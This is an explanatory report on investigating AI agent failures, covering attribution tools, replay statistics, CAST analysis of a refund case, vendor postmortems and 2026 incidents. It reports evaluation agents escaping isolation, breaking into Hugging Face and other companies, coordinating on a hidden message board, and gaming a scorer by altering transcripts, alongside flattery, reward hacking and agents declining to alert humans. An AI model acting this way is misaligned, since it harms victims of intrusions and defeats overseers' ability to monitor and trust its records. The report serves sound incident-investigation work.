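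The Who&When labels and AgentScope also identify failures by different rules. According to Bi and colleagues, people labelling Who&When usually marked the first mistake, even though a capable agent may later correct it. AgentScope picks the failure with the greatest effect on the outcome. When the two disagree, AgentScope's answer is scored as wrong, even though it may be a later step in the same chain of events. In the invoice example, one expert could choose the outdated procedure and another the final approval.

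Experts disagree even when they follow the same written instructions. Two people independently labelled 126 cases for AgentTriage, and a third settled at least one disagreement in 17.5 per cent of them. A tool that matches the final labels 95 per cent of the time on such cases may partly be matching the third person's preferences.

Many of the test sets are also small. AgentScope gave 15 correct answers out of 58, so its true rate on similar traces could plausibly be between 16 and 38 per cent. Artificial faults also add uncertainty, because researchers can insert only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Their advantage is that researchers know where each fault is, which is rarely the case in a real incident.

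### Replay with one change

All of these methods predict what would have happened if one step had been different. An investigator can test the prediction by running the task again with that step corrected. For the jacket refund, the test would go like this:

1. Engineers restore the task to the moment before span 05, using the recorded messages and tool results. They connect a dummy payment tool.
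2. They give the agent the current 30-day page in place of the old one.
3. The agent continues from there, and they note whether it tries to pay.
4. They repeat this many times, and also run the task the same number of times with the old page.

The recording covers only what the agent did on Monday. If the agent gets a different page, it might run a search that isn't in the recording, so the engineers need a working copy of the order system and the index as well as the saved results.

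If the agent tries to pay in 18 of 20 runs with the old page and in none of 20 with the current one, that is strong evidence that the page made the difference. A single run of each would be much weaker evidence, because the model's output varies. Huo and colleagues point out that current testing tools give little help with replaying the random parts of a run. With a random agent, f(σ) in the formula is no longer just 0 or 1, so the investigator has to estimate how much the correction lowers the failure rate.

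Replaying a run takes more effort than reading its trace, so it makes sense to combine them. A model can read the trace and propose three steps as likely causes of the failure, and engineers can then test those three by replay.

Rare failures need many runs. Suppose a failure occurs in 5 per cent of runs and the runs are independent. Each run has a 95 per cent chance of showing no failure, so the chance that n runs all show none is 0.95ⁿ. To have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure once, engineers need

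1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, which is 58.4, so they need 59 runs.

The same calculation applies to testing a fix. If a failure used to occur in 5 per cent of runs and an engineer sees none in ten runs after the change, a useless fix would have produced that result 60 per cent of the time. After 59 clean runs, the engineer can reject a failure rate of 5 per cent or more at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The failure could still occur at a lower rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, there is a 55 per cent chance that it would not appear in 59 runs, and ruling out that rate takes 299 clean runs. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out failure rates above about 3/n.

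This assumes that the engineer already knows the old failure rate, perhaps from thousands of recorded tasks. Otherwise the engineer has to run the old version alongside the new one, with the same number of runs for each. If only one failure appears, it is almost no evidence about the fix, because with a useless fix it would be equally likely to appear in either version. If five failures appear, the chance that a useless fix would leave all of them in the old version is about 1 in 32. At a 5 per cent failure rate, the old version needs about 100 runs to produce five failures, so the comparison takes about 200 runs in total.

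Trying many fixes makes a lucky result more likely. If an engineer tests ten useless changes on 59 runs each, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one shows no failures. The engineer should therefore test a change that appears to work again on new runs before relying on it.

### What the diagnosis establishes

A good diagnosis from a trace identifies a step and a component within one recorded run. For the jacket refund, these are span 05 and version 48 of the search index. Replay can also show that the agent would almost always have refused the refund if given the current page instead. Neither the diagnosis nor the replay shows that the other 399 wrong refunds had the same cause.

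Staff can look for the cause by comparing traces. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shortens long traces, diagnoses each one, and counts how often each error appears across a group. If all 400 wrong refunds used version 48 of the index and none of the earlier refunds did, staff would first suspect the index. But if the developer also updated the model on Monday morning, every wrong refund used the new model too, and comparing traces cannot show which change was responsible. Staff could test this by replaying the task once with the old index and the new model, and once with the new index and the old model.

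Diagnosing models also make mistakes, and other models may not detect them. Yang and colleagues had experts and a language model score reports on 150 failed runs. For one method's report on runs in which agents called tools, the experts' score was 40 out of 100 and the language model's was 80.7. The model's scores were higher than the experts' for every method and every kind of task. A retailer that uses a second model to approve the first one's diagnoses could accept a well-written but wrong explanation. A person should therefore check the cited spans before anyone changes the system.

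The trace of the jacket refund also begins when the customer writes in, hours after the website rebuild finished. No span records who configured the rebuild or why nobody checked the new index.

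## What does a full investigation ask that blocking and traces cannot answer?

Pausing the refund tool stops the retailer from losing more money, and the jacket trace shows what the agent read and did for one customer. To learn about the decisions behind the website rebuild, somebody has to interview the web team. A full investigation includes such interviews and has five questions to answer:

1. How many runs went wrong, and whom did they affect?
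2. Why did the behaviour arise?
3. Why did the existing checks miss it?
4. Which decisions allowed it?
5. Does the fix cover the whole class of failure, or only this case?

Answering even the first question takes more than counting payments. The ledger shows 400 wrong refunds, but it doesn't show which shoppers bought something because the website's chat assistant had told them about the old 90-day policy.

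### CAST and the refund case

In their May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) for investigating security incidents, because an agent system's risks often come from how its models, people, guardrails, data and tools interact. An investigator who examines each part separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST for accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, and it counts managers and teams among the controls, along with software. The investigator works in five steps:

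1. Describe the loss and the limit that should have prevented it.
2. Draw a diagram of everyone and everything meant to enforce that limit, with the instructions they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each of them, ask what they were responsible for, what they did, and why it seemed right at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that run through the whole diagram, such as teams that don't talk to each other.
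5. Recommend changes, and have someone check later that they work.

In the refund case, the limit is that the agent pays only what the current policy allows. Suppose the interviews produce these answers:

| Who | What they control | What they did | Why it seemed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web team | The index, through website rebuilds | Ran a rebuild that restored the old page | Nobody had told them that an agent reads the index |
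| Policy manager | Which policy pages are current | Withdrew the 90-day page but never looked at the index | Believed that withdrawing a page removed it everywhere |
| Payments team | Limits on refunds | Set a limit for each refund but none for each hour | Expected one large mistake, not 400 small ones |
| Supervisor | The refund tool's off switch | Paused the tool after 400 wrong refunds | Received the day's figures only at 7 p.m. |

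The web team could change the index without a review, and the policy manager, the only person who would have recognised the old page, never saw it. There was also no limit on total refunds. Repairing the publishing software removes the page, but the manager still can't see what the agent reads. An investigator using CAST would therefore also recommend that the manager approve each new index and that the supervisor get hourly figures.

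CAST doesn't rank causes or estimate how much each contributed, and it relies on people's memories of why they did something that turned out badly. Investigators also have to decide where to stop, because they can always look for a further cause, such as why nobody told the web team, and then why telling them was nobody's job. The six agencies recommend the method without showing it applied to an AI incident, so the case for using it there still rests mostly on other fields.

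### Four failures in products already in use

Three companies have published accounts of failures that reached their customers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, far too eager to please. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three overlapping infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers a 2026 case involving its coding agent. xAI explained on X why its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on that platform, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation at length.

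| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Claude, August and September 2025 | Claude Code, March and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First signs** | User feedback and internal signals after release | Posts that xAI and X users saw the next morning | User complaints from early August | User complaints from early March |
| **Duration** | About five days | 16 hours | Six weeks on Anthropic's own service | Nearly seven weeks |
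| **What stopped it** | A prompt change, then a return to the previous model | Switching off public replies, then removing the code | A routing fix and the rollback of two changes | Two reversed settings and a bug fix |
| **Cause the company named** | Several training changes in combination | Old instructions that a code update added to the prompt | Misrouted requests, a server misconfiguration and a compiler bug | Less reasoning by default, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and a length limit in the prompt |
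| **What the checks failed to show** | Flattery, which no pre-release test measured | xAI named no test that should have caught the update | The decline that users reported | The complaints' causes, which tests and staff use did not reproduce at first |

In the Grok case, xAI announced a block three days before it gave the cause. On the first evening, it said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

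### How many runs, and which people?

Anthropic published the most detailed figures. From 5 August 2025, it misrouted some Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8 per cent, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent.

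The share of people affected is larger than the share of requests affected because each person sends many requests. At a constant fault rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sent 100 independent requests would have a 55 per cent chance of hitting the fault at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But the requests weren't independent, because once one had reached a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got a string of bad answers while others noticed nothing, which is one reason users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

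These figures count misrouted messages, not harm. Anthropic did not estimate how much faulty code its customers accepted and kept.

OpenAI gave no count of the people affected. It said that the updated GPT-4o had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If all of them had used the updated model and one in 10,000 had made a rash decision because of it, that would be 50,000 people. Finding them would mean searching private conversations for decisions that people mostly carried out after closing the chat.

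NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that many of Grok's public posts soon disappeared, which makes them harder to count. In one, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an apparently unrelated X account, and accused her of celebrating children's deaths. Removing such a post limits the damage, but xAI would need a saved copy to find the people Grok had accused.

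### Why did the behaviour arise?

xAI's update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added a set of retired instructions to Grok's prompt. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time and compare the results. It blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to echo extremist views already in a thread.

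This applies the replay method from the jacket refund to a prompt. xAI did not publish failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was. It is also unclear why an instruction about tone had such an extreme effect on the model's output. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models are initially trained on unfiltered online data. An investigator could test how much the model itself contributed by giving the same instructions and threads to a different model.

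The cause OpenAI gives is harder to test because it lies in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, software scores them with several reward signals, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

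OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To confirm it, engineers would have to retrain the model with and without each change. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model, and OpenAI mentions more than three changes. The company does not report running such a test. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it would be for a fault that engineers could quickly switch on and off.

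Even faults in ordinary code can be hard to diagnose. One of Anthropic's came from a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. Some parts of the calculation ran at a different numerical precision from others, so they could give different results for which next word was most probable, and that word was sometimes dropped. Fixing this exposed another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The second bug appeared or disappeared depending on what ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. This was a sensible way to protect customers, but it leaves open whether the bug ever affected Sonnet 4.

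### Why did the checks miss it?

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release, and most of the results were good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with other users', people liked it. But people may well like being flattered, so a test of what they like is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, even though, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025), the company's published rules for its models had an entire section against it.

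Anthropic's checks in 2025 failed for several reasons. Its models often recover from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely moved. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody connected them to that day's traffic change, which looked routine. Privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read customers' conversations, particularly those that customers had not sent in as feedback, so engineers often couldn't look at the examples of bad answers they needed.

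In the 2026 case, the product Anthropic's staff used differed from the one its customers had. On 26 March the company released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, and Claude gradually lost track of why it was doing what it was doing. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

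Weeks of testing failed to detect a drop in quality from the length limit, an instruction to the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Anthropic found the drop only during the investigation, when it ran a wider set of tests and one showed a 3 per cent decline.

A drop that small is easy to miss. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of its tasks before a change and 67 per cent after. With independent runs and the usual 5 per cent significance level, engineers need about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number, but engineers will still usually miss the drop with a suite of a few hundred tasks.

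### Which decisions allowed it?

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when test results are good.

Software engineer and blogger Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" but compared the longer second one to a good report on a service outage. The main difference for an investigator is that in the second post OpenAI describes the choice it faced before release, while in the first it says only that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

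On 4 March 2026, Anthropic deliberately lowered the amount of reasoning that Claude Code does by default, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown that this made results slightly worse but waits much shorter. Users soon complained, and Anthropic tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On 7 April it reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff". A trace could show which setting a session used, but not whether shorter waits were worth slightly worse results.

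It is harder to establish why a company made a change than when it did. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to save itself money and used speed as an excuse. Anthropic's account mentions both speed and the cost to users of resuming a session. Someone with access to the internal discussion could check what the team was trying to achieve, but the public can't.

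xAI said the least about decisions. Its explanation starts with the code update and does not cover who approved it or why the retired instructions were still in the code. It described tests that it runs on new models and on the complete chatbot before release, but not whether this update went through them.

### Does the fix cover the whole class?

The compiler bug shows how a repair can leave the larger problem in place. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which then reached customers.

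Grok had related problems in May and July 2025. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that after the May incident, xAI promised safeguards to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without a review. In July, unwanted instructions entered the prompt again, this time through a code update. xAI has not said whether the new review covered such updates. If it covered only direct edits to the prompt, code updates could still change the prompt without that review.

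Anthropic's two cases are a harder test of whether an investigation prevents a whole class of failures, because the company had drawn lessons from the first. In September 2025 it promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on the systems that customers use, and better tools for following up complaints. The 2026 faults were in the Claude Code product, not in the servers that run the model. Anthropic says it could immediately rule out the servers, and the earlier improvements may have helped with that. But users again noticed the problem first, and their complaints were again hard to tell apart from the usual ones. The 2025 fixes may have covered server faults, but they did not cover changes that make the product worse without any test showing it.

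After the second case, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version, test every prompt change on each model, and release risky changes gradually. These measures better address the wider class of faults. Before a company relies on such promises, it can test them by deliberately introducing a harmless fault of the same kind. The retailer could add an outdated delivery page to a test index, or change one sentence in the agent's prompt, and see whether anyone has to approve the change.

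An investigator should also check that a repair has reached everyone. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status page, reported mitigations for all the causes and no ongoing issues. According to the later postmortem, the routing fix reached all of Anthropic's own service only by 16 September and all of Amazon's by 18 September. Few requests were probably still going wrong by then, but a customer on either service could have ruled out the fault too early.

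### Who should investigate?

In all four cases the company investigated itself. The main argument for this is that its engineers can read the code, see when each change went out and run experiments on the real system.

People without that access have pointed to other causes. Before xAI gave its explanation, NPR reported that Grok's behaviour appeared to come from a line in its published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support. xAI removed that line but later blamed the three retired lines, which outsiders could not have seen in the published prompt. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared ChatGPT's hidden prompts from before and after the GPT-4o rollback and found changes that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on the Sunday night as a stopgap, so he may have found that fix rather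 than the cause.

The Claude Code case is more mixed. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which gives the same figures, linked this change to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users. Claude wrote that analysis, and most of the January logs, which would have shown the earlier behaviour, no longer existed.

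Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that the change only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. He wrote that the analysis was probably distorted because the saved files no longer contained the raw reasoning. Outsiders could not have checked that themselves. In the same reply, he defended the lower reasoning setting as the best balance for most users, but Anthropic later reversed it. The outside analysis was probably wrong about the mechanism but right that something had got worse. InfoQ judged that the reported symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic eventually named.

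A company also has reasons to end an investigation early. A technical fault is less embarrassing than a manager's decision, and a detailed account may help someone sue. The people who approved a release may also decide what the public learns about it. An independent investigator has less to lose by asking about deadlines, costs and ignored warnings.

Independent investigators can also compare companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes analyzing a single incident from searching for patterns across many, and says both are at an early stage in AI safety. It cites 2024 work by Mylius that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a failure. This method takes little effort, but its results can be no more reliable than the reports. For example, a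 model given only the first day's coverage of Grok would probably have identified the published prompt as the cause.

Outside investigations take longer, need scarce experts, and may expose customers' conversations or details that attackers could use. Engineers may also write less frankly about mistakes if they expect outsiders to read what they write.

After a plane crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board brings in the airline and the manufacturer for their technical knowledge, but the board itself decides the probable cause. US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it somewhat easier for companies to cooperate. A similar board for AI agents would need the records that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep for investigators.

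That arrangement seems right for severe failures. The company should start at once, because evidence disappears and its engineers know where to look. If people have been seriously hurt, an outside investigator should then direct the experiments, interview the managers and write the findings. A full outside inquiry would make little sense for a $48,000 loss at a retailer. An internal auditor would be enough to lead that investigation, whereas the web team, the policy manager and the payments team would each be investigating themselves if they led it.

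## What did the investigations of the 2026 agent incidents establish, and what did they leave open?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was investigating a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. During that investigation, it let three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research work on its premises for six days to examine the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

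The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working break-in. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, on isolated computers that should not have been able to reach the internet. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers.

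### The response, day by day

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left each other notes on an internal server during training, and later used it to reach the internet | One OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server and scanned the network | Staff on call traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
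| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the administrator rights, saved the server's storage, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 and 17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
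| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 and 21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, and then told the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from this record that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The 27 June alert is the clearest example. The monitoring software worked. Staff identified the right evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but still advised letting the test run. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July.

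The repair of 5 and 6 July failed the fifth test of a full investigation, which is whether a fix covers the whole class of failure. Responders preserved evidence, revoked credentials and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. But the agents in the next round of tests had the same kinds of impossible task and the same server. They found another flaw and were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server started.

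The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. OpenAI says it is building software that can quickly halt an evaluation across the company.

By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and OpenAI's responders had not ended it. METR found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

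Shutting down the research model also took several attempts. OpenAI reported all workloads of that model family stopped by 23 July, ended training and use of the model on 25 July, and found one more version still running on 29 July. To carry out an order to pause similar agents, even the company that built them needs a complete inventory.

### How two companies found that they had the same incident

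Hugging Face had logs of the intruder's actions but did not know who was behind them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know at first that they showed an attack on another company.

Stolen credentials linked the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them, and it had also seen the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account while investigating. Neither company could have made the connection alone, which supports giving victims technical details early, before anyone is sure of the cause.

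Hugging Face had trouble analysing its logs because commercial AI providers' guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article says that Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, on its own machines and reconstructed about 17,600 events. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR's researchers had the same problem at OpenAI, which gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters. A response plan should therefore include a model that will analyse attack logs, and the response team should test it on old logs before an incident.

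### How three researchers read the records of 1,200 agents

OpenAI gave the researchers a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. Nobody could read them all, so the researchers had to find the parts that needed human review, as any monitoring team does, but with far more text per case.

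Most of the board's entries were fragments of files, which software reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen a clock, then estimated the times in between.

The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human. The model listed relevant passages and rated each from 1 to 5. Another AI agent read the highest-rated passages and a random sample, then wrote up its conclusions. The researchers checked these by hand where they could. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and METR took no payment.

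The researchers also checked how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. The roughly 285 transcripts from their second visit, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30 per cent of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple text search for the board's name, which produced a larger set. In that set, the researchers found the exact action for 93 of the 100 messages and a likely author for six more. With one miss in a sample of 100, the set could still contain as little as about 95 per cent of the activity.

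This check takes little work, and the retailer could use it too. An investigator could draw 100 payments from the ledger and see how many have a trace before concluding that all the wrong refunds had one cause.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

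### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR both report that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, but they differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it was solutions to their tasks. METR concludes it was mainly information about how the automated scorer worked.

METR's evidence is stronger. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way, so they didn't submit them. OpenAI's setup had no such check, and the agents could have passed immediately. Because they already had the answers, they had little reason to steal them but good reason to look for information about the scorer.

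The researchers also examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer, and 89 mentioned finding a solution or other agents' records. An AI analyst then picked one main motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says that the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's account is therefore incomplete, but it probably fits some of the agents.

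The difference affects the repair. Keeping test answers off the internet would have removed OpenAI's version of the motive, but not METR's.

An account based only on Hugging Face's logs was more mistaken. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's postmortem and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may be right, but the claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking conflicts with the agents' written reasoning, in which METR often found them recognising that they were out of bounds. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Written reasoning can mislead, but here it provides evidence of what the agents recognised, which no log of actions could show.

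### Did the agents alter the evidence?

The reports seem to contradict each other about the agents' records. OpenAI says it saw attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its set, in which agents had made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log from the transcripts that METR received. But METR thought that any scorer OpenAI used would probably have read transcripts like these. METR could not resolve the point because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI reviewed METR's drafts, but its report does not explain the difference.

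All the altered calls that METR found were small, obvious experiments by agents trying to fool the automated scorer. The researchers found no sign that agents had rewritten large parts of a transcript, though they say that successful tampering might leave no sign. Their first search for deception missed the altered calls, which they discovered only on the third visit. A hash chain cannot detect this kind of change, so an investigator would need a second record of the same action from a system that the agent could not reach.

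### The limits of the outside review

OpenAI set the review period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore did not cover the message boards in May or the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

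The researchers could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. This was sensible containment, but it ruled out the replay method, so nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the same agents would have behaved differently if given solvable tasks.

The researchers also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an incident in which it had taken part. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a harmless change. The researchers found no deliberate lies but say they might not have recognised them. Two months later, in October, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices that recommend a check by models from a different family, and this case is a good reason to do so.

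OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that the report omits nothing important to its conclusions except where noted, though METR had to paraphrase many of the agents' thoughts because OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing.

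These terms differ greatly from those of an air-crash inquiry, in which the investigator decides what to examine. The review still produced findings that OpenAI's report lacks, including the evidence about the scorer and the altered transcripts. Much of the evidence came from the second and third visits, and a review that ended after the two days first planned would have rested on less than half of it.

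### OpenAI's explanation of the behaviour

OpenAI names a combination of three causes: impossible tasks, a model trained to keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal.

The evidence for the first is good. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

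It is less clear how many tasks were truly impossible. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be solved in the intended way, which would be at least 269 tasks. Either that estimate is too high, or models have earned credit on about 70 tasks in some other way, which would mean the test had been rewarding the wrong behaviour for some time.

OpenAI found similar evidence when it searched its training records. In one example, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was using, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents also learned in training to share information through improvised channels, and the more serious cases rose sharply.

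A rising trend fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the model was also becoming more capable over the same run. OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the faulty tasks, and METR's agreement excluded the question. METR had earlier proposed that independent investigators trace such behaviour to specific training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

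The reports contain even less information about people's decisions. OpenAI does not explain why staff thought the test could continue on 27 June or why it approved the restart on 7 July. It says that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents and that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Anthropic's search of old test runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search for similar events in 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, and four of those runs affected the same organisation (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest incident happened in April.

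These were also evaluations in which the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, but the cause was different. Claude's task was to find a secret on another machine in an invented network. Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was connected to the internet. Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise. By contrast, OpenAI's agents often knew that they were going outside their exercise.

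Neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic began its search on 23 July. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. According to The State of AI, two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins either. The earliest break-in went undetected for at least 12 weeks, and Anthropic discovered the break-ins because it had read about another company's accident.

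Only about one run in 23,500 was harmful, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six harmful ones. Anthropic could find them because it had kept the records and knew, after OpenAI's disclosure, what to search for. The retailer can run the same kind of search whenever it reads about a new kind of failure, as far back as its traces go.

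The victims of the earliest incident may no longer have had audit logs of it when Anthropic published its post on 30 July. At least 91 days had passed, and many organisations keep audit logs for only 90 days.

Closing the internet connection would not prevent every failure of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. As of 31 August, Anthropic was still analysing this case and its own three.

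### The Medicare and Google cases

The delays that the Mitiga co-founder criticised in TechRadar include two related cases. An OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, but OpenAI did not notify Australia until 10 September. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had breached three companies in May. He classes both as incidents from training and evaluation, not customer deployments.

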